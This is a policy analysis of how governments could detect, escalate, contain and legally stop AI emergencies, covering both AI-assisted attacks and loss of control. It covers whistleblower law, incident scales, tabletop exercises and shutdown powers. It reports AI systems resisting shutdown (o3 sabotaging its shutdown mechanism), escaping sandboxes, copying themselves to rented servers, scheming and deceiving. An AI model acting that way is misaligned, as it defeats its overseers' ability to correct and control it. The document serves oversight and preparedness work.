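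The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was meant to protect whistleblowers after the Enron scandal, but at first it rarely did. The law professor Richard Moberly examined its first three years and found that 3.6% of complainants won at the Labor Department's initial stage and 6.5% won on appeal. Many lost because the law didn't cover them or because they missed a 90-day deadline, so no one decided whether their employer had retaliated. The AI bill would also send complaints to the Labor Department first. It would allow six years instead of 90 days, but claims could still fail because of how it defines who and what it covers.

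Financial rewards may work better than protection. In the same study, employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where they can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2011, giving them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in their cases. The AI bill offers no rewards, and it isn't obvious how they would work, since a near miss may lead to no fine. Even 30% of California's maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo risked.

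Some evidence also supports internal channels like the one SB 53 requires. The accounting researchers Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 900 American companies. Those that received more reports later had about 7% fewer lawsuits and paid about 20% less to settle them. Companies that encourage reports may also be better run, so the reports may explain only part of the difference.

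The evidence from nuclear power comes mostly from individual cases. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the engineer George Galatis complained for years that operators were moving hot fuel into a storage pool faster than the plant's licence allowed. By 1996 all three reactors were shut. Two stayed shut for more than two years and one never reopened, and the regulator fined the owner $2.1 million. Nuclear licences are so detailed that an unsafe practice usually breaks a rule, as it did at Millstone, and a law that protects only reports of violations is good enough in that industry. AI developers have no such licence, so the same kind of law leaves many more reports of danger unprotected.

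Aviation offers an example of whistleblower protection that covered too few people. A US federal law passed in 2000 protected airline staff who reported safety problems, but it did not clearly cover employees of aircraft manufacturers. Congress added them in December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. A manager at Boeing's factory had warned his superiors about production problems before the first crash. However, investigators mainly blamed the aircraft's flight-control software, so his warning might not have prevented either crash even if his superiors had acted on it.

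### Secrets and false alarms

Developers' objection that reports will expose trade secrets is a strong argument against unrestricted public disclosure but a weak one against confidential reports to officials. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of the public record and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before sharing a report. Since 2016, federal law has also let people give trade secrets to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The server engineer could therefore risk a lawsuit if he handed over the agent's logs. The weapons tester's report needs secrecy for a different reason, because an attacker could use the instructions if she attached them.

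If an agent escaped during a classified project, insiders might be the only people able to raise the alarm, but they are harder to protect than other employees. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and the EU directive does not override national rules on classified information. Employees can report classified concerns to cleared inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress, but they have to know that these channels exist. *Watchdog* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the NSA's nondisclosure agreements do not comply with whistleblower law, and that the agency routinely fails to teach its staff their rights. The NSA is one of the two bodies to which developers are supposed to send voluntary reports of control incidents.

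Some reports will be false alarms, since an alert can disappear because of a software bug. A false alarm does little harm if the report is confidential, perhaps leading to a phone call and a request for logs. An office for AI reports could probably read every one, because AI companies employ far fewer people than the firms the SEC oversees. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The office would need staff who can tell a bug from an AI agent that is hiding its work.

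A less familiar objection is that companies might respond to stronger protection by letting fewer employees see the monitoring logs. Testers could still find weapons advice by questioning the model, but hidden behaviour by AI agents would be much harder to notice. None of these laws requires a developer to give its own staff access to the logs.

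## Planning the response: detection, escalation and command

The server engineer's warning is useful only if the official who receives it knows whom to call next. An emergency plan specifies this in advance, along with the warning signs, the levels of danger, who may declare an emergency and lead the response, and how they will contain the harm, inform the public and return to normal.

Governments have had plans for epidemics and ordinary hacking for decades, so officials would know some of the rules for responding to an attack planned with an AI model. Loss of control over an AI system is much newer to them, and most recent proposals deal with it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Officials may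 also mean different things by the term. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced systems.

### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies watch for attacks by listing in advance what an enemy would have to do first, such as moving fuel to a border, and then looking for evidence of it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They list seven indicators:

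- **scheming:** covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate
- **manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control
- **deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs
- **self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- **unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what its operator allowed
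- **goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere
- **drift:** gradually losing its safe behaviour after release

Researchers have already seen all seven, often in experiments. In a Palisade Research test, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Other evidence is much weaker. The paper counts insecure code from AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found security flaws in about 12% of AI-written files. An alert system that counted ordinary insecure code would be triggered every day, and officials would soon ignore it.

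The list also can't reveal a person who plans an attack with a model's help, because the model may be doing what its user asks. Signs of such a plan appear in the user's conversations, in purchases of materials and eventually in hospitals, so developers' misuse teams, police and doctors look for them.

Under the regime described in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing that the model is safe enough to deploy. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours to a government agency, which could coordinate containment if necessary. This could cover both misuse, such as a jailbreak that produced weapons advice, and loss of control, such as an agent that got out of its sandbox, even if nobody had been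 hurt. The proposal's weakness is that the developer writes the claims, and few events would count as incidents under a vague case.

### Grading the danger

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The criteria sort incidents into "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) and "discard". Three events lead straight to "escalate", even if no one has been harmed: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leave the developer, or the developer loses control of the model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox.

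Under one proposal, acting before harm occurs is justified when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. A developer that finds a customer asking about nerve agents is in this position, as is a cloud company that finds a strange model on its servers.

They then tried the criteria on ten incidents. They rated AI-assisted espionage by a state "escalate", an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy only "alert", and an alleged ricin plot "discard". "Discard" means that no international response is needed, and national police could still handle the plot. But a government that adopted these criteria for its own duty desk would have to change them, or it could drop a poisoning case.

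Other authors' scales measure different things. None of them graded the Hugging Face breach, so the last column is an inference from their definitions.

| Scale | What it grades | Levels | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | How far signs of lost control have spread, from research to everyday use | 0 to 5 | Anywhere from 1 to 4 |
| Gruetzemacher | How much infrastructure officials must restrict | 0 to 2 | 0 at most |
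| Gomez and colleagues | Whether an incident needs an international response | Discard, alert, escalate | Escalate |

The breach began in a controlled test, which points to level 1 on the first scale, but it also caused real harm and met at least three of the seven indicators, which points to level 4. Gruetzemacher classifies incidents by the response needed to end them, and the companies ended this breach without anyone restricting infrastructure. His scheme covers only catastrophes, so it might not apply to this breach.

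None of these answers is wrong, but an official can't do much with all of them during an emergency. The scale that American agencies use for cyberattacks is more practical because a high grade has a fixed consequence. It runs from 0 to 5, and the agencies normally form a joint coordination group for an incident at level 3 or above. An AI scale could work the same way, with one level at which officials call a duty officer and another at which ministers meet.

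Grading incidents one at a time can also hide patterns. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU rules for banks require firms to add up computer failures with the same root cause, while California's law considers only a single incident. Under their criteria, analysts would treat related events as a cluster. The unauthorised message boards that agents set up in 2026 might each have looked minor, but together they showed that several models were learning the same behaviour.

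### Who declares an emergency, and who leads

China has the most unified arrangements on paper. Its Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The national emergency plan lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to Zhang and colleagues. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued a separate guide for companies that offer generative AI. It sets four severity levels for AI incidents and sorts security incidents into ten types.

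Local officials in China already use the same four phases for earthquakes and epidemics, and that experience should help after an AI-aided attack. It is less clear how well the system would work against a runaway model. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their own proposals concern the first two phases, an aim they compare to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes.

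The US plan for cyberattacks divides leadership among several agencies. In the 2016 version, the FBI pursues the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency (now CISA) helps the victims, and the Director of National Intelligence's office supplies intelligence. This division works when a criminal uses an AI model to carry out an attack. If an AI agent escaped, CISA could still help a victim such as Hugging Face, but the FBI would have no attacker to pursue, and the plan doesn't assign any agency to recapture the agent.

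The White House may fill this gap through the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces his statement, which assigns the task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War, among the members.

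The task force has 120 days to report, which means by 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Its reported charter covers both dangers. At the first meeting, members asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) on the conservative site RedState.

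Press accounts describe a task force that reviews and recommends, and none mentions authority to command a response. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that it will suggest ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal authorities and leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress has not authorised it. The White House can extend the task force's work or hand its functions to an agency, but it could also let the task force end. Still, if a model escaped this winter, the government would have a list of senior people who have already met to discuss the subject, which it lacked in July.

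Britain relies on its lead departments in an emergency, and ministers meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee, when the emergency is serious enough. The National Security Council (Resilience), which the UK Government set up in July 2024, oversees longer-term preparation. Government gets the most practice with cyberattacks, and nobody in it gets comparable practice with runaway AI agents. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 204 of the 429 incidents in the National Cyber Security Centre's 2025 review were "nationally significant", or about four a week.

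According to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. A coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, on which the Cabinet Office has asked for views, is one opportunity to address this.

Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, proposes that emergency arrangements start automatically when an event meets a condition the government has defined in advance. That would help if people lost control of an AI system, where hours may matter and officials may hesitate because nobody has been hurt. The institute also wants courts and strict transparency rules to limit emergency powers. It would give AI safety institutes a formal role as technical authorities, with staff close to the politicians who make the decisions.

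### Calling other governments

A runaway model may use computers in several countries, some of which may be rivals. In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI. The American side also announced a channel for AI incidents. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, which was useful because each side could explain what it was doing before the other assumed the worst. An AI channel would need to do the same when an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network.

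Chatham House also suggests that allied countries form rapid-response teams from their AI safety institutes, which already test models together. Such a team could help study a runaway agent or find out how a model contributed to an attack. It would probably be more useful for a runaway agent, because police and health agencies already have foreign counterparts to call after an attack.

### Containing an AI system

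Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of containment for different causes. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials should take increasingly severe measures, with higher approval for each step, and stay on each step until they have verified that the system is contained. If the trouble comes from many systems interacting too fast, he prefers circuit breakers, which stop activity automatically and are easy to reset, like trading halts on stock exchanges. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected.

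He warns that automatic measures are poorly suited to the most drastic shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much damage. Even reliable devices will produce some false alarms if enough of them are installed. If each of 500 data centres had a breaker that tripped by mistake once in 10,000 days, there would be about 18 false trips a year. That would be a nuisance if each trip paused one building for an hour, but unacceptable if each shut down the power grid.

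Chatham House uses "circuit breaker" for a device that reacts to what a model produces, such as an answer that would solve the main obstacle to a chemical attack. Automatic protection can therefore cover misuse too. But the device has to work before the user gets the answer, because the user would still have the information if the model were cut off afterwards.

Gruetzemacher's three classes of severity correspond to the following measures:

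- **Class 0:** stronger monitoring or isolating a system, up to the disruption of a single data centre
- **Class 1:** shutting down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots
- **Class 2:** shutting down power and production, even though this could cut off medicine, food and water for billions of people

Class 2 is meant for cases where the alternative is permanent human disempowerment, and he says it would require extremely confident verification of the threat. But his scheme does not cover detection or verification, and he concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. The most drastic step therefore depends on evidence that officials may not have, and rehearsal would not solve that problem.

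After stopping the system, officials also have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or it may start again. One idea, from the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, is to use an AI agent to hunt the runaway one. Gruetzemacher notes that this agent would probably have to be about as unconstrained as its target, which would give officials a second system to worry about. The safest course would be to replace all the affected computers and networks, but he doubts that a government would do this unless it faced a near-existential disaster.

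The end of a disease outbreak is easier to confirm, because doctors can test whether a person is infected and health officials can count the days since the last case. Nobody has a test that proves no copy of an AI model is left.

### Two emergencies, hour by hour

Both cases in this table are invented and set in the United States in January 2027. In each, time is counted from when someone outside the AI developer notices that something is wrong.

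| Hour | An unreleased model on rented computers | An outbreak after AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cloud company's fraud team finds 200 servers rented with a stolen payment card and running a large AI model. It calls the FBI. | A hospital tells the state health department about three patients with a lung infection that its laboratory can't identify. |
| 2 | The company saves the servers' logs. The FBI asks AI developers whose model it is. | The hospital isolates the patients and sends samples to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). |
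| 6 | A developer recognises its own unreleased model. The FBI suspects a foreign thief. | The CDC finds signs that somebody altered the virus in a laboratory, and calls the FBI. |
| 8 | The FBI would like to watch who uses the servers. The developer wants them off, and the cloud company disconnects them. | The state health officer orders the patients' contacts to stay at home. |
| 14 | The logs show no human user. Engineers conclude that the developer's own agent copied the model. The FBI calls CAISSI. | Two of the patients turn out to work at the same private laboratory, and the state closes it. The FBI can't tell an accident from an attack. |
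| 24 | The developer finds payments to a cloud company abroad. The State Department contacts that country's government. | There are 19 patients in two states. The health secretary considers declaring a public health emergency. |
| 36 | The foreign company disconnects a second copy. Nobody can show that there isn't a third. | A laboratory worker says that an AI model helped to plan the experiment. The FBI asks its developer for the records. |
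| 72 | White House officials have to decide whether every large cloud company should search its machines. | CAISSI and government biologists test what the model contributed. People infected before the laboratory closed are still falling ill. |

In both cases, someone has to confirm the report, save the evidence, find the developer, warn other governments and keep a record of decisions. The FBI also starts both investigations without knowing whether anyone intended harm. For roughly the first half-day, one duty office with a good contact list could handle either case.

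The cases differ most in who is in charge.

| | Rented computers | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects it | The cloud company's fraud team | The hospital |
| Who owns the response | The FBI while it looks like theft; after hour 14, no agency clearly does | The state health department, with the CDC's help; the FBI owns the criminal investigation |
| Who decides on containment | The cloud company and the developer | The state health officer |
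| Who can declare an emergency | Possibly the president, but no official has a rule for when | The health secretary |

At hour 14 the first case changes from a crime to a control failure, so officials need different expertise. A plan could avoid a pause by naming the new leader beforehand, or by leaving the FBI in charge, with CAISI as its adviser, until the White House decides otherwise. The outbreak case also changes when the laboratory worker comes forward, but the health department continues its response. Switching off the model wouldn't help any of the patients, although the developer should quickly check whether other customers have asked for similar help.

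Delay also matters more with a runaway model than with a disease outbreak. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, a day's delay would leave 16 times as many to find. If infections doubled every three days, a day's delay would mean about 26% more patients. Both rates are guesses, and a model that needs expensive machines might spread slowly or not at all. But at rates like these, officials may need approval to act within an hour for a runaway model, while health officers can usually wait for a laboratory result.

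Officials in the first case must also consider whether the agent can read their messages. If it has gained access to the developer's email, they need phones or computers that it can't reach. In the second case, ordinary communications should be safe.

### Telling the public and returning to normal

The advice people need during an outbreak hardly depends on its cause. Officials can describe the symptoms and ask contacts to stay at home long before they know whether an AI model was involved. Announcing an "AI-made virus" at hour 36 on one worker's word would be a mistake. Chatham House says disputes over the origin of COVID-19 encouraged conspiracy theories and divided people, and it recommends joint investigations and independent sources of evidence.

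After a model escapes, most people can do nothing useful, and the urgent message is for cloud companies and network operators. An early public statement could still be worthwhile, because the story is likely to leak and people may otherwise imagine something worse. Advice to the public is much harder to write if machines in the street become dangerous. In RAND's simulated crisis, some participants wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be a threat, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

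Recovery also differs between emergencies. After an outbreak, hospitals clear their backlogs and investigators publish what went wrong at the laboratory. After a control failure, Gruetzemacher proposes restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers have checked them. He would judge a recovery by its speed, but also by whether governments still function and whether people have kept their freedom to choose what happens next.

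Governments are also most willing to agree on new rules in the aftermath of a crisis. Chatham House advises them to have drafts ready. For example, an amendment to phase down HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, existed for years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. A draft agreement on AI would need separate parts for weapons and for runaway systems, so diplomats could use whichever part fitted the crisis.

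### What exercises have exposed

The most detailed rehearsal of an AI emergency comes from RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour simulations, starting in spring 2025, of a meeting of the US National Security Council's senior members. In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, water and power, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack and are spreading around the world.

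If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if rogue agents were responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they asked for a faster way to identify the source. They also named measures that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

The participants didn't know which machines, if any, the government could switch off. They had no list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. In one run, someone pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing, more than a year before Washington announced one.

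The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so unsurprisingly everyone wanted to know it. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last run, so most of the advice came from analysts. The exercise shows what such people would ask for, but not whether any of it would work. RAND planned further runs in which participants would have some of the missing tools.

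The Institute for Security and Technology held two tabletop exercises that included elements of a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the exercises revealed a gap in how well people understand the consequences of such a loss. It is useful to find this gap before an emergency, because a minister who first hears the term during one will need it explained before making a decision.

RAND's scenario did not include an outbreak, so it could not test whether one team can manage both dangers. A harder exercise would start the two invented cases on the same morning. The FBI would have to divide its investigators, both cases would need CAISI's few specialists by the second day, and someone would have to decide which case to handle first.

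## Legal power to stop a model, a company or a data centre

A duty officer can phone a cloud company and ask it to disconnect a runaway model. If the company refuses, or a developer thinks officials are exaggerating, the government needs legal power to compel them. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In most countries, lawyers would have to stretch statutes written for wars, floods and arms exports to cover AI.

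The table lists five orders a government might need to give, with the law that comes closest to allowing each.

| Order | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a released model | AI Act, Articles 93 and 101 | Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | No specific law; officials used export controls in June 2026 |
| Halt training or internal use | Probably none in the AI Act | Emergency regulations | None; the Defense Production Act is untested for this |
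| Make a cloud company cut off computing power | None in the AI Act; national law varies | Emergency regulations | Court orders if there is a crime; emergency economic powers if the threat is foreign |
| Seize evidence | Police powers, and the AI Office's right to demand information | Police warrants and court orders | Warrants and subpoenas |
| Act on systems abroad | Fines on any provider that sells in the EU | Requests to other governments | Orders to American companies; sanctions; requests |

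### Withdrawing a released model

Only the EU has a law written specifically for stopping an AI model. Under its *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". Oddly, a milder request needs more evidence. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the Union. It can also negotiate with the provider before making a request, and then make the provider's promises binding.

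The European Commission cannot switch a model off itself, but it can fine a provider that ignores its request. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 94 normally gives a provider at least ten working days to comment before the Commission requests a measure, except in urgent cases.

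Britain has no law on withdrawing AI models, so ministers would turn to Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. It lets them make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including requisitioning or destroying property. They must be satisfied that:

- an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen
- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it
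- the need is urgent
- existing laws might be too slow or not effective enough

The act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare can include deaths, injuries, damage to property, and disruption of money, food, energy, communications, transport or health services. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay, so an order could follow within hours. The act is weaker on punishment, with a maximum prison term of three months for disobeying the regulations. Ministers didn't use these powers even for COVID-19, when Parliament passed a separate act.

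The United States has no statute on withdrawing a model either, but in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone.

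The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the law behind such letters covers activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and that Commerce has used the letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of this power against a model unprecedented.

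The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality but cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China. It is also doubtful whether answering a prompt "exports" a model, because the user never sees the weights, and the department itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the controls did not already cover it.

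A customer sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduces, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

### Halting training or internal use

Stopping training matters mainly for loss of control, because the agents that reached Hugging Face came out of a test. The EU's AI Act is of little help here, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 93 covers models already on it. The Commission might have more say over further training of a released model. British ministers could in theory stop a training run by emergency regulation, but they would have to show that it threatened serious damage, which is hard when the model is still on its developer's computers.

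In the United States, the most likely legal basis for stopping a model, company or data centre is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under the act, the president can require companies to put national defence orders ahead of others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. A government lawyer could argue that "allocating" computing power allows the president to take it away from a dangerous training run, but no court has considered this. The maximum penalty for wilful disobedience is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The act was designed to make companies produce things, so it would be easier to use to obtain a model for the army than to stop anyone training one.

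State law doesn't fill the gap. California's SB 53 relies on civil penalties that the attorney general asks a court to impose. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Newsom has since changed his approach. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations from a panel of four experts that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue"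 AI* (2026) reports that the plan describes several layers of intervention rather than a single switch.

The state would need new legislation for all of this. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

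### Cutting off computing power

If a model has copied itself to rented servers, ordering its developer to act won't stop it, and officials need power over whoever owns the machines. The AI Act gives the Commission no such power, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the companies that provide them. Each member state would have to use its own police or emergency law, so stopping a model spread across four countries could take four procedures. British regulations could apply to any data centre in the country. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was also drafted to let ministers direct large data centres to act against cyber threats to national security.

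American officials would look first at the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest once he declares a national emergency. But the threat has to come at least in substantial part from outside the United States, and the act does not let him restrict "informational materials", which might include what a model writes. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities, but only during a war or the threat of one.

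Courts have sometimes authorised the government to stop harmful software. In 2011 a US federal judge let the government take over the servers behind Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send the malicious program a command to stop. The Justice Department brought that case against 13 unnamed people for fraud and illegal interception. If no human is behind a runaway agent, the government could try suing its developer, but an order against the developer wouldn't automatically bind a cloud company hosting the agent.

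In a state of emergency, California's governor can also use all of the state's police powers and commandeer private property. The law lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes of such an emergency. To use these powers against an escaped agent, he would have to argue that it put people and property in extreme peril, and nobody has tried that argument.

To enforce any of these orders, officials would need to know where to act. The Future Society also notes that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

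### Evidence and systems abroad

Governments that suspect a crime have stronger powers to collect evidence than to stop a system. American investigators can require a cloud company to keep records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant. Since 2018, a valid warrant has also obliged American providers to hand over data they hold on foreign servers. British police can get search warrants and court orders for documents. In the EU, rules that took effect in August 2026 let prosecutors and judges in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. An emergency normally means an imminent threat to someone's life or safety.

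Civil regulators are slower. California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI but still went to court in November, complaining that the company had handed over little.

Stopping a machine in another country is much harder. Fines can persuade a foreign provider that wants to keep selling in Europe, and sanctions can cut a cloud company off from American customers, but neither would work within hours. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, gives its members 24-hour contact points that can ask one another to preserve data, but it deals with criminal offences, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. A military cyber unit might be able to disable the servers without the host country's permission, at the risk of a serious dispute.

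### When there is no crime

Two hypothetical cases show how much a government's legal power to intervene depends on the cause of an emergency. In one, a terrorist cell has used a model to plan a nerve-agent attack. In the other, an American developer's unreleased agent has copied itself to rented servers in several countries, but nobody has been hurt so far.

| Law | What it requires | The plot | The copied agent |
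|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Reason to believe there was a crime | Yes | Doubtful, since crimes normally need a person who meant to commit them |
| Civil Contingencies Act | A threat of serious damage | Yes | Only if ministers expect harm to follow |
| US emergency economic powers | A threat substantially from abroad | If the cell has foreign links | Probably not, since it began in an American laboratory |
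| EU eight-hour evidence order | Normally, an imminent threat to life or safety | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 93 | A model on the EU market | If the model is on sale there | Probably not |

Officials hardly need new laws to deal with a plot to use a chemical or biological weapon. Making a chemical weapon is a crime even if nobody uses it, and British police can arrest a suspected terrorist without a warrant and hold them for up to 14 days. If the attack succeeds, or if the weapon is a virus, health officials can isolate patients and close buildings. Treaties set out how foreign police forces should help.

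For the copied agent, nearly every answer is "no" or "perhaps". The Medicare breach was a mild example of the same problem, as it apparently broke no Australian law. Most of these powers might become available only after the agent had harmed somebody.

Police can arrest a cell that misuses a model, but criminal law gives them no clear right to withdraw the model, even if other customers could get the same help from it. A power to withdraw models would therefore help both to counter misuse and to control AI systems. A power to stop training or search data centres would mostly help with control.

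### Who stopped what in 2026

| Date | What stopped | Who decided | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers | The US Commerce Department | A suspected way round the safeguards |
| By 29 July | The OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack, and their derivatives | OpenAI | The attack |
| 28 July | Tests in which agents had left their sandbox's rules behind | UK AISI, which was running them | Unsanctioned actions on the internet |
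| November to at least January | Pre-training of Anthropic's next flagship model | Anthropic | Safeguards the company thought too weak |

The only order a government imposed on a company in this list concerned a released model and a worry about misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decided every halt to training or internal use. These few cases are limited evidence, since a company that has already stopped doesn't need an order. But nobody outside OpenAI could have overruled the staff who decided on 27 June to let the run continue, or made sure in July that the company had shut down every saved version.

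Anthropic's delay shows how much a voluntary pause leaves to the company. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training, the long first stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay, that smaller-scale research would continue, and that he would extend the pause if he wasn't satisfied by January. Eleven days earlier the company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. Its new shareholders may be less patient with a second delay, particularly if competitors keep training.

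Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that only a law can make every company comply, and he wants a regulator with the power to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. Such a law would also suit a large company that can afford the testing, though that doesn't make it a bad idea.

The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary requests to AI developers. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an executive order in early June asked developers for up to 30 days to assess their models before release. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic within two weeks. In September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence added only voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes that the executive order President Trump signed the same day has no enforcement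 provision and puts no duties on companies.

### The case against emergency powers

The most obvious danger of a shutdown power is that a government will use it against a company it dislikes. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company reportedly refused to change its models' safety settings. A federal court blocked the designation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. When the June letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

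The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. Since Commerce published neither its evidence nor its reasons, outsiders couldn't judge whether the directive addressed a real danger or was meant to punish the company.

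Emergency powers can also give the state control of a dangerous model. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act allows ministers to requisition property, with or without compensation, and the US Defense Production Act can require companies to fill government orders first. A government that seized a runaway agent's model in the name of safety might find it useful for espionage, which would give most people who worry about AI concentrating power another reason for concern.

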